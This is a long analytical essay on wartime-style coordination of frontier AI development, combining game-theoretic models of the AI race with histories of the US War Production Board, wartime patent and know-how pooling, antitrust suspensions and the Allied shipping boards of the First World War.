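# Wartime-style coordination of AI development as an alternative to dominance by one actor

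## What wartime-style coordination for AI means and what it is meant to prevent

In wartime-style coordination of AI development, competing firms or states temporarily pool or ration key inputs and knowledge, under public direction, to counter a shared danger. The precedent comes from the two world wars, when Allied governments managed ships, food and raw materials through joint boards. Supporters see it as an alternative to dominance by one actor, in which a company or state gets so far ahead in AI that the others can no longer check it. They also hope to ease the race that the prospect of such dominance sets off.

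### Terms and the state of the technology

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These companies train and run their models on compute, meaning computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. Definitions vary, but most of those in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, share the idea of a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, over a general range and with some autonomy.

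Superintelligence is AI beyond AGI, far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The term recently gained a second use in the US government. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order binds only the executive branch and does not change the legal definition of AI, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*. Writers on AI risk still use the older, narrower sense.

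Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, in its full form without human involvement. It has partly begun. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, although people still chose which problems to work on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in September that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation.

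### Two fears about a single winner

The fear of lasting control is that a developer whose models do much of its research will pull ahead and use its lead to build better models sooner, widening a gap that would close in most industries. The developer, or the government behind it, would eventually turn that lead into economic or military power that nobody else can resist. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call this outcome lock-in and give the example of a stable, global authoritarian regime. Trump expects a contest of this kind. He told reporters, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

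No single actor has a dominant position yet. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate from November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A lead of that size matters little if progress is steady, but it matters a great deal if the leader's progress compounds.

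Even AGI might not let a state dominate a rival great power. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that it would not give a state a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear rival. The attacker could not rehearse the strike under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, isolated networks and other ways of delivering a weapon. Even a state with an enormous economic lead therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The argument seems sound, but it does not show that states without nuclear weapons, or the citizens of the winning state, would be safe from domination. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail may still attack first.

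The other fear is that the race itself will end in disaster. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, compares the developers to passengers who fight over the steering wheel and crash the car long before it arrives anywhere. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. The two fears reinforce each other, because the more a government or company believes that the winner takes everything, the more risk it will take to win.

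### The race as a game between two developers

A small game shows how developers who both want safety can end up without it. The payoffs come from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Each of two developers works either safely or unsafely throughout. If both work safely, each expects 59 points. If only one cuts corners, it takes the prize and stands to collect 121.6 points, while its careful rival keeps the 5.4 it earned along the way. If both cut corners, each stands to collect 68. A developer that cuts corners also runs a risk of disaster, which wipes out everything it has gained. With that risk at 30%, the expected payoffs are as follows, with developer A's first:

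| | B works safely | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A works safely** | 59 / 59 | 5.4 / 85.1 |
| **A cuts corners** | 85.1 / 5.4 | 47.6 / 47.6 |

If B is careful, A gets 85.1 by cutting corners and 59 by being careful too. If B cuts corners, A gets 47.6 by doing the same and 5.4 by staying careful. A does better by cutting corners either way, and so does B. They therefore both get 47.6, although each would prefer the 59 that comes from both being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, applied the term to the AI companies in 2026, when more than 1,200 of their employees petitioned for a slower pace.

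Whether two developers need an agreement depends on the size of the risk. Below about 13%, two reckless developers do better than two careful ones, so neither has a selfish reason to want an agreement. From there up to 51.5%, the dilemma holds. Both would do better if both were careful, but each gains by breaking a promise to be careful, so a promise alone is worth little. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, each developer does best by matching what the other does, and they need only enough confidence in each other to both choose care, which is the better outcome. Above 92.1%, both work safely without any agreement.

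These thresholds assume that disaster strikes only the developer that cut corners. If it ruins both, the careful developer's 5.4 points shrink by the same factor as the 68 it could have had by also cutting corners, so cutting corners is still the best response to a reckless rival unless disaster is certain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for the race to AGI, where the shared catastrophe cancels out of the comparison between moving now and waiting, and the fear that the other side will move first determines the choice.

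*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a worst case in which companies cut back on safety until even the winner barely benefits from winning. Companies may also gain no advantage over each other, because *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that if they all cut back equally, their relative positions stay much the same.

### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, extended the race to any number of teams and examined how the teams' knowledge affects the outcome. In their model, each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's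 success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team does not care who wins; at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher *μ* is, the more winning depends on capability rather than on skipping precautions.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *seε*/*μ*. It also loses *ε*/*n* from the added risk in cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams and with enmity *e*, and falls to zero once *μ* reaches *en*.

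The answer changes when teams know more. For *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk because a leader that sees a rival close behind has to drop precautions to stay in front. When all capabilities are public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. Halving enmity (*e*) cuts the risk for five teams that know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, from 60% to 20%. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer when teams know only their own capability and skill counts heavily. In that case only weak teams drop precautions, and a weak team seldom wins against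 many others. At *μ* = 10, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that groups should merge, share technology and build trust. More recently, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly found in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts them toward speed. But the safest number of teams in such a model is one, because a team with no rivals has nobody to outrun. This gives rise to the fear of lasting control by one actor. The model does not cover what the winner does with its power, except to the extent that the losers' enmity reflects it. Wartime-style coordination is an attempt to get the safety of having fewer competitors without giving a single owner control of the result.

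The finding about knowledge, which seems to count against inspections, depends on the assumption that teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a full stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. If the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper studies. At intermediate levels, both racing and holding back are equilibria, and at high levels only holding back is. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

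This second model is the better guide for an arrangement that lasts months or years, and it supports openness about what companies have built. But the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so they will race at levels of risk that the public might find intolerable.

Sarah Kreps makes a different case for openness in the collection that bears her name. She argues that the danger is a long period in which no state knows how far its rivals have come, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable than a slow one. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed itself is dangerous because companies already cut corners under commercial pressure. Their disagreement depends on whether competitors would stay transparent. Little in the game theory suggests that they would, since a firm with a hidden lead benefits from keeping it hidden.

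### What an emergency regime adds to ordinary regulation

Ordinary regulation sets rules for each company's conduct but leaves the companies to compete. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 takes the same approach. Each company runs its own controls, brings in an outside auditor and reports to a committee of its board, on the premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Such rules can make cutting corners less attractive, but they do not reduce the reward for being first.

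A wartime regime starts from a shared threat. Chatham House (2026), a London policy institute, wants governments to prepare diplomatic back-channels for an AI crisis, modelled on Cold War hotlines. It argues that durable rules for AI may come only in a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse for politicians than coordinating. An essay in the Alexander Hamilton Society's journal traces earlier American mobilisations to the Axis victories of 1940, the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and Japanese chipmakers in the 1980s. Those threats all came from foreign rivals, whereas much of the danger from AI comes from the work of the partners themselves, some of whom are also rivals.

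Allocation means dividing a scarce input among users by administrative decision instead of by price. For frontier AI, the obvious input to allocate is compute. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that another ten-thousandfold increase is possible by 2030. A training run of that size would need tens of millions of chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. So few organisations can pay for this that a public board could in principle monitor all of them and reserve part of the compute supply for safety research. Allocation becomes less effective if developers learn to train frontier models with far fewer chips.

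The regime also suspends some competition rules, which normally stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. A pact to slow AI development looks much like a cartel. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

Pooling knowledge is a less certain benefit. In Young's model, developers draw on a common stock of knowledge that becomes more valuable as more of them contribute. They keep cooperating if those gains are large, audits are affordable and penalties are credible, though Young only sketches the proof. Under the model of Armstrong and colleagues, pooling also carries a risk, because it brings the laggards closer to the leader, who then has less room for precautions if the race resumes. Pooling therefore seems safe only if the speed of development is also limited.

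Last, the regime has a planned end, though how long it should run depends on its purpose. Amodei favours pacing, which means limiting the speed of frontier progress so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Barnett and Scher want the ability to halt frontier development altogether and accept that a halt might last decades, which would make the emergency hard to distinguish from a permanent system for governing AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a decades-long halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

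### Three ways to organise the emergency

A national project is a single AI development effort directed by one government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the American government will take control as suddenly as it mobilised in the Second World War, and that the leading companies will merge more or less voluntarily. A national project would end the race inside one country but could intensify the race between countries. If it succeeded, it would produce the dominance that other forms of coordination are supposed to avoid. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of lock-in, war and loss of control as high under an American project, and the risk of misuse as low. Their institute campaigns for a halt, but a national project does involve a trade-off between misuse and the other risks.

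An agreement among companies does not change who owns them. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose one in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. Companies could start quickly, and they know the technology best. But the agreement would cover only those who sign, and companies would judge the danger to the public themselves unless a government directed the process.

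In an arrangement among states, governments agree on limits, divide inputs or build AI together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that a group of "bridge powers" pool data, computing infrastructure and research to reach the frontier and perhaps pass it. This would add a competitor to the AI race. Other proposals would include the United States and China and slow the race down. Those require verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping the agreement without having to trust them.

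These forms of coordination can also follow one another. Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators working within each company, moves on to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt to include authoritarian governments.

### Five questions for every case

Five questions make the historical cases and the modern proposals comparable.

- **Who decides?** A board of rival firms, a minister and an international council will divide the same chips differently.
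- **What do the members pool?** Sharing ships or chips is easier to reverse than sharing knowledge, which nobody can take back.
- **How do they check compliance?** In the prisoner's dilemma each side gains by cheating, so the answer largely settles whether the arrangement can hold at all.
- **Who gains power?** Any body that can ration compute has some of the control that people fear in a dominant company or state, and the members with the most to contribute may come out stronger than they went in.
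- **How does it end?** Peace gave the wartime boards a natural finish. An AI emergency has no enemy who can surrender, so its founders would have to name the condition for closing it in advance, and decide who gets the chips, the models and the knowledge on the day it closes.

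## American war production, 1941 to 1945

President Roosevelt created the War Production Board on 16 January 1942, less than six weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. It replaced two weaker agencies, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. Despite the agency's name, its board members could only advise. The chairman, Donald Nelson, a former purchasing executive at the retailer Sears, held all its powers, according to *Defensive War*, part of the government's official history of the home front.

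Those powers came mainly from the Second War Powers Act, which let the president put military orders ahead of all others and allocate any scarce material or factory as he saw fit. Roosevelt delegated both powers to the Board. During the war the Board issued about 350 orders limiting or stopping production of particular goods, and about 400 banning wasteful uses of scarce materials, such as chrome on baby carriages. It could also seize property but rarely did. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) counts seven seizures by the Board that year and 46 by other agencies.

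Private firms kept their factories and their managers, although the government paid for most of the new plants. Nelson left the buying to the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, which built merchant ships. He thought a new purchasing agency would have trouble recruiting and would slow production. His decision avoided a break in contracting, but the Board had to find materials for orders it had never approved.

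### Why priority ratings failed

The Board inherited a priority system in which each order carried a rating of A, B or C, with ten grades under each letter, and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. A contractor with an A rating could apply it to any material it judged it needed. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) explain in *The Paradox of Planning* that officials tended to give every contract the top rating so that nobody could blame them for a delay, and that contractors did the same with their subcontracts. When too many orders were rated A-1, the government split that grade into ten, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added AA and AAA above them.

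Relabelling priority ratings could not cope with the volume of military orders. In the first six months of 1942 the services placed more than $100 billion of contracts, more than the American economy had ever produced in a year. In June, as many as 130,000 applications for ratings reached Washington in a week. Ratings determined which orders were filled first but did not reduce the demand for materials. They also had no expiry date, and officials issued more of them than the supply could cover. A top rating therefore became merely a "hunting license" for materials, with no guarantee of getting them.

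*Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same official history, describes the results. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines. That summer scores, perhaps hundreds, of production lines stopped briefly because materials ran out.

One remedy was to order less. In January 1942 the Board calculated that the services' plans for the year totalled about $60 billion, against an estimated capacity of $40 billion. Industry produced 10% more than the estimate, but still far less than the plans required. In October the Board's planners reported that the $115 billion programme for 1943 was impossible too, and Nelson, with Roosevelt's backing, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise it. The Army's supply programme for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion by November, about what the Army received. *Full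 Tide of War* treats such cuts as a first step towards maximum output, because every factory in an overloaded economy is short of something.

The Board also tried to assign materials plant by plant. Under its Production Requirements Plan, manufacturers reported their orders and stocks to officials in Washington, who told each company how much it could buy. The reports revealed large surplus stocks, but the Board had too few staff to run the system, and the Army opposed it.

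### The Controlled Materials Plan

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had chaired the Army and Navy's joint munitions board, designed the replacement. He brought the rival camps together behind locked doors, along with advisers from Britain, which already allocated its steel. The Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan on 2 November 1942, started it in April 1943 and made it compulsory in July. The plan covered only steel, copper and aluminium, because Eberstadt expected that controlling those three metals would make it possible to direct nearly everything else.

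The Plan worked in quarterly rounds:

1. Prime contractors drew up a bill of materials for each product. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) required them to list the metal in every part, including the metal lost as scrap, and on request to state how many months before delivery it had to arrive.
2. The "claimant agencies", which were the government bodies that bought or sponsored the goods, used these bills to work out how much metal their programmes needed. There were seven agencies at first, including the War and Navy Departments and an office for civilian supply, and 13 by 1944.
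3. The Board's Requirements Committee compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
4. Each agency cut its programmes to fit and divided its allotment among its prime contractors.
5. The prime contractors passed part of their allotments on to subcontractors. Every allotment had a number, which served as a ration ticket.
6. The mills filled orders that carried a number and reported their shipments to the Board. Cheating was a crime, punishable by a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both.

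Makers of common parts such as bolts and electric motors, which went into many different products, got their allotments directly from the Board.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff give the figures for carbon steel in the last quarter of 1943:

| Stage | Million short tons |
|---|---|
| Agencies' stated needs | 19.6 |
| Expected supply | 15.4 |
| Allotted to agencies | 16.7 |
| Passed on to prime contractors | 15.9 |

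The agencies asked for 27% more steel than the Board expected the mills to supply. The Board allotted them about 85% of what they asked for, which was still 9% more than the expected supply. It over-allotted on purpose, because some allotments always went unused when a plant lacked workers or a programme changed.

Suppose a shipyard needs 60,000 tons of steel for 20 ships and its agency passes on the average cut. The yard gets tickets for 51,000 tons, enough for 17 ships. It orders 45,000 tons itself and gives tickets for the other 6,000 to the subcontractors that make its masts and hatches. Under the old ratings, the yard and its competitors would all have held top-rated orders for all the steel they needed, and the mill would have had to choose at random which orders to leave unfilled.

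Government agencies did not always play fair with one another, even though they were fighting the same war. The office that allocated aluminium shapes to aircraft makers overstated its needs to get a larger share, and for two quarters it did not force the matching cuts in planned production. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite an earlier history that describes this as a "double set of books".

The Plan also did not ration components such as valves, motors and bearings, so a ship with plenty of steel could still wait months for its turbines. From February 1943 the Board scheduled critical components separately. Buyers needed its approval to order the scarcest ones, and the Board could choose the factory. Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric, ran this scheduling and clashed with Eberstadt over who controlled the Board's industry divisions. Nelson sided with Wilson and dismissed Eberstadt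 that February, before the Plan had come into force.

### Whether the controls explain the output

Many historians have credited the Plan with the American production miracle. The most influential, the journalist Eliot Janeway, pointed out in 1951 that munitions output nearly doubled from 1942, the year before the Plan, to 1943.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that monthly munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak by July 1943, when the Plan became compulsory, a sequence hidden by annual totals. Their statistical tests find that growth sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. In between, only ammunition growth sped up again, in February 1943, two months before the Plan began. They also infer from the unused allotments that metals were probably no longer very scarce, because people do not let valuable allotments lapse. The Board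 partly supported this in its own report for 1944, where it wrote that by the spring shortages of workers and components, not metals, were limiting production.

They tentatively suggest that the mobilisation was more like a gold rush. The government offered generous prices and financed the factories, and firms and workers went where the money was. Corporate profits after tax rose about 40% between 1939 and 1942. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which critics had accused of expanding too slowly, tripled its output between 1941 and 1943 once government contracts offered it good profits at little risk.

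The timing is strong evidence that the Plan did not cause the boom, though it may have helped a little. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cannot rule out some effect on productivity in aircraft factories, and they estimate that it could have added at most about 12% in the Maritime Commission's shipyards. Their case against controls in general is weaker. The bans on civilian goods and the first cuts to impossible programmes came in 1942, before the Plan, and may be one reason metals were plentiful by the time it started.

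According to Field (2023), in *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, manufacturing productivity fell sharply between 1941 and 1945 despite high output, mainly because factories had to switch abruptly to unfamiliar products.

### Pooling rubber patents and penicillin know-how

By early 1942 Japan had cut off more than 90% of American imports of natural rubber. The United States had several ways of making synthetic rubber, but different companies owned them. Time magazine reported that on 19 December 1941, after pressure from the Justice Department, all the American owners pooled their patents in the Rubber Reserve Company, a government corporation. The owners included Standard Oil of New Jersey, which held patents on buna, the synthetic most useful for tyres. Standard Oil and the four big tyre makers, Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone and U.S. Rubber, also agreed to share technical information.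 In March 1942 the industry and the government agreed on a common recipe, and the companies then built and ran government-owned plants.

Information from the pool was slow to reach others. Rubber Reserve's agreement with four large rubber companies allowed only Rubber Reserve to pass on information about their processes, and the War Production Board's own rubber branch spent six weeks getting such data released. The government also failed to obtain the Soviet Union's long-tested methods, although Moscow had offered them. A committee under the financier Bernard Baruch criticised both failures in September 1942. Roosevelt then ordered the appointment of a single Rubber Director within the Board, and Nelson chose the railway president William Jeffers.

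American output of synthetic rubber grew from under 10,000 tons in 1941 to roughly 230,000 in 1943 and more than 700,000 in 1944. The growth was rapid, but officials in 1942 had expected over 500,000 tons for 1943. Field finds that the rubber shortage hurt both productivity and the country's military capability. Pooling the patents removed a legal obstacle early on, but the plants still had to be built, and they competed with warships and aviation fuel production for the same valves and steel.

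Penicillin producers exchanged know-how more directly. Bio Based Press' *Chemistry vs. bacteria, # 22. 'America First'* reports that Merck and Squibb agreed to work together in February 1942 and that Pfizer joined them in September, under antitrust arrangements with the government. The War Production Board eventually worked with 21 companies and several university groups. Its penicillin coordinator, Albert Elder, asked them to share useful scientific information and manufacturing methods freely. Medicines Law & Policy's *Ensuring IP rights aren't a barrier to scaling up* (2021) quotes his reasoning that one producer might improve the process so much that using the change in every plant would quickly meet the whole country's needs. The largest firms were reportedly reluctant to share everything, but mould samples, secret reports and scientists did move between laboratories.

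Penicillin output rose more than 300-fold, from about 21 billion units in 1943 to about 6.8 trillion in 1945. It is hard to say how much of the increase came from sharing, because the same years also brought better strains of mould, new factories and large government research contracts.

### Who suspended the antitrust laws, and on what terms

Companies that met to divide up war work had reason to fear antitrust prosecution. In April 1941, before the United States entered the war, Attorney General Robert Jackson set out in a letter the terms on which they could cooperate. *Utilization of the Sherman Act and the Price Emergency*, by Fowler Hamilton, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust section for national defence, reproduces the letter. Industry committees could collect information and give advice, but they could not set policy or put pressure on any firm. A defence agency had to clear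 the general plan with the Justice Department and then make each request to each firm in writing. A firm that acted on such a request in good faith would not face prosecution, though the department could still ask a court to stop the practice. When this procedure was later used, a government official called and chaired the meetings and kept full minutes.

Companies used this procedure to license aircraft patents to each other and raise ammonia production. They also used it to jointly reduce car production and tin use.

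In March 1942 the Secretary of War and the Secretary of the Navy each gained the power to have an antitrust case postponed by stating that it would seriously interfere with the war effort. The Attorney General could contest a postponement only by appealing to the president. Postponement did not clear the company, and cases of actual fraud against the government still went ahead.

Three months later the U.S. Congress (1942) passed an antitrust exemption. After consulting the Attorney General, the chairman of the War Production Board could certify that something he had asked companies to do was "requisite to the prosecution of the war". Nobody could then bring an antitrust prosecution or civil suit over it. The Attorney General had to publish each certificate and report to Congress at least every 120 days, and the chairman could withdraw a certificate at any time. In 1941 prosecutors had to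 approve plans, but under the new law the chairman made the decision and only had to consult them.

The exemption was set to expire within six months of the war's end. Congress repealed it in July 1947, according to the U.S. Code's *Small Business Mobilization Act* (2012). The Defense Production Act of 1950 revived the idea for voluntary agreements among companies, and the provision is now in the U.S. Code under *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*.

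Hamilton's article shows why the prosecutors wanted conditions. Their prewar investigations had found private agreements, often with German partners, that restricted production of magnesium, optical instruments, synthetic rubber and other military goods. Hamilton worried that executives would keep restricting output during the war to protect their postwar markets.

### Large firms, small firms and the end of the controls

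Historians often put the hundred largest contractors' share of wartime prime contracts at about two thirds. That figure is plausible given a July 1941 count, which Hamilton cites, in which 56 corporations held almost three quarters of the value of Army and Navy supply contracts. The count suggests that concentration was already high before the War Production Board existed. The two figures cannot show whether it rose or fell during the war, because they cover different periods and numbers of firms. Both also overstate the large firms' share of the actual work, some of which went to subcontractors.

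The rush of early 1942 made things worse. *Defensive War* concludes that the government financed new factories for large corporations while many small plants that could have made parts went underused. In places such as Toledo, Ohio, some small firms had already formed pools to bid for contracts together.

The law that created the antitrust exemption also set up the Smaller War Plants Corporation, with $150 million of capital. The Corporation could lend to small firms, lease them machinery, or take on a government contract itself and divide the work among them. If the Board's chairman certified that a small firm was competent, military buyers had to accept the certification, and Congress acknowledged that they might have to pay such firms higher prices. But the Corporation came too late to shape the main wave of contracts, and its capital was only about 0.15% of what the services had committed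 in the first half of 1942. If the two-thirds figure is right, the Corporation did not change the overall pattern.

The armed services also had considerable power under the arrangement. Roosevelt and Congress refused their repeated attempts to control the whole economy, but the services kept control of contracts and placed officers throughout the Board. The committee that divided materials consisted largely of the claimants. *Defensive War* judges that they sometimes gave too little to railways, workers' housing and aid to the Allies.

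The controls ended with the war. The Plan ran for ten quarters, and the Board closed in November 1945. The government sold its main rubber plants to private companies over the following decade. The companies kept the know-how they had exchanged.

### The "Arsenal of Democracy" as a model for AI

The Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, whose title adapts Roosevelt's phrase "arsenal of democracy", proposes a National AGI Consortium modelled partly on the War Production Board. Companies would hold a majority on the consortium's board and match the federal money. The consortium would speed up permits for power supplies, share compute and pay for common research, including safety research. Congress would have to renew it every five years. The consortium is meant to keep the United States ahead of China, so if it worked as intended, it would bring dominance by one state closer.

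Some of the essay's historical claims are also doubtful. Nelson alone had authority over American war production, so companies never held a majority vote on it, although he and many of his staff came from business. The essay says that about 90% of American manufacturing had converted to war production by 1944. That year, direct military and export uses took about 65% of the carbon steel that the Board allotted and 92% of the aluminium. Including indirect war uses would raise the steel figure, but probably not to 90%.

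The wartime comparison is harder to use as an argument for slowing AI down. In 1942 one government was paying for almost everything firms could make, so cooperation was profitable, whereas a company that accepts pacing gives up sales. If Landon-Lane and Rockoff are right that money was the main force behind the mobilisation, pacing would have to work without that force, or even against it.

The Board's whole Plan also depended on engineers' lists of materials, which could give the steel in a tank to the pound. Nobody can write such a list for a dangerous AI capability, so a regulator could ration chips perfectly and still misjudge what companies would build with them. Elder's argument for sharing raises another problem, because sharing one laboratory's breakthrough with all the others would speed up the whole field.

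The war economy also involved a good deal of restraint. In April 1942 the Board banned new factory construction without its approval, a measure close to a cap on AI data centres. The ban worked poorly at first because projects the military requested got automatic approval, and *Defensive War* credits the eventual slowdown more to shortages and persuasion than to the ban. The halt to car production held much better. Car makers had tanks and aircraft engines to build instead, which suggests that AI companies would accept limits more readily if someone paid them for other work, such as safety research.

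The failure of the priority ratings may be the most useful precedent. If a public board gave companies earlier access to chips for projects labelled as safety research or national defence, companies would soon label most of their projects that way, and the board would have to allot fixed quantities, as Eberstadt did.

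## Allied shipping and supply boards in two world wars

The War Production Board could divide steel among American factories because they were all in one country, under one president. In both world wars, the Allies created boards to divide ships, food and raw materials among states that could not give each other orders. These boards are a close precedent for governments that want to share out compute.

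### Why ships ran short in 1917

Until the winter of 1916–17 the Allies could usually find ships for essential imports and worried mainly about paying for them. Then German submarines began sinking merchant ships without warning, and the United States' entry into the war largely solved the problem of money. *Allied Shipping Control* (Salter, 1921) reports that Britain lost an average of 24 ocean-going ships a month in 1916 and about 80 a month in the first half of 1917. By the end of 1917 Britain, France and Italy had 18 million tons of shipping between them, down from 24.5 million before the war, and they were using 5.5 million of it directly for their forces.

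Assigning a ship also meant choosing its cargo, so shipping officials had to decide between wheat and shells, although they were experts in neither.

A joint shipping committee set up in January 1917 failed because it had neither ministers who could set policy nor officials who could carry it out. In November Britain, France and Italy agreed to share the burden of carrying food, and a conference in Paris then created the Allied Maritime Transport Council, with the United States as a fourth member. Some delegates wanted an international board with full control of a common fleet. The conference rejected the idea, mainly because no country, least of all Britain or the United States, would let foreigners outvote it on the use of its own ships.

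### How the Council compared and cut national demands

The Council had two ministers each from Britain, France and Italy and a delegate from the United States. It met only four times before the war ended. Between meetings, the Transport Executive did the work. This was a group of four officials in London chaired by Salter, who also ran the requisitioning of British ships.

At the Council's first meeting, in March 1918, a balance sheet showed that its members wanted to import 10 million tons more than their ships could carry. To close the gap, the Council extended a system that the Allies already used for wheat. There were eventually twenty Programme Committees, each for a commodity such as sugar, wool or steel. Where possible, their members were the officials who managed that commodity at home. They compared needs, harvests and stocks, challenged each other's figures and drew up a single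 import programme. If a programme was too big for the ships, the Executive sent it back, and the committee decided how to spread the cut, guided by the principle of equal sacrifice.

Food caused the hardest argument. In July 1918 the four countries' food ministers, who had come close to local starvation the winter before, asked for 4.5 million tons more than in the previous year. Salter's Executive had expected a smaller request, because the harvest was better. It proposed the previous year's consumption as a ceiling. The ministers refused, saying that this would endanger civilian morale, but they agreed to mark 18.5 million tons as their absolute minimum. The Council settled the matter at its last wartime meeting, which ended on 2 October. For the year to August 1919, the European Allies' programmes came out as follows:

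| Million tons | Requested | Allotted | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, including oats for army horses | 27.0 | 22.0 | 5.0 |
| Munitions and their raw materials | 22.0 | 17.8 | 4.2 |
| Total | 49.0 | 39.8 | 9.2 |

The Council softened the cuts by giving munitions preference in the autumn and winter, when barns were full and armies were preparing for spring, and giving food preference later. It also tested requests by their effect on troop numbers. Every 5,000 tons of imports saved would let the Allies keep another 1,000 American soldiers in France, so a department that wanted one more cargo knew how many soldiers the army would have to give up for it.

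Pooling information also saved ships without cutting anything. Italy was using fast passenger liners to carry food while Britain and the United States were putting soldiers on less suitable vessels, so the Executive swapped them. In a larger case, Italy burned about 600,000 tons of coal a month but had imported only 440,000 a month in 1917, and its reserves were gone. The Executive arranged for mines in southern France to supply part of the coal, which shortened the sea voyage, and for Britain to replace it with coal shipped to France across the Channel. Italy received 99% of the planned amount. France never got the replacement coal, because its ports were clogged and British miners had left for the army.

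Ships were much easier to check than claims of need. The Executive's staff tracked practically every ocean-going vessel in the world, and all four governments could see the records. Officials had to guess at stocks held privately and on farms, and Salter says that everyone who submitted an estimate was tempted to leave a little margin. With practice, the shipping officials learned roughly how much to discount the estimates. A board that allocated compute would probably have the same problem, since it could count chips far more reliably than it could judge how many a laboratory needed.

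### Why officials with national jobs could decide together

The Council directly controlled only about 500,000 tons of chartered neutral ships. Its decisions about other ships took effect because the people who made them also ran the responsible ministries at home. If the British minister for shipping agreed at the Council to send wheat to Italy, he could order his own ministry to send it. A delegate without a department would have had to persuade someone else to give the order.

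Salter thought timing mattered just as much. If four governments each work out a policy, get their cabinets to approve it and only then meet, each has its pride at stake and the strongest bargainer wins. The members of the Executive talked while policies were still "plastic". Each of them argued the Allies' case to his own government as well as his country's case to his colleagues in London. This meant telling foreign colleagues things a government would normally keep to itself, and Salter admitted it raised delicate questions of loyalty. It worked because the four men saw each other constantly and came to trust one another.

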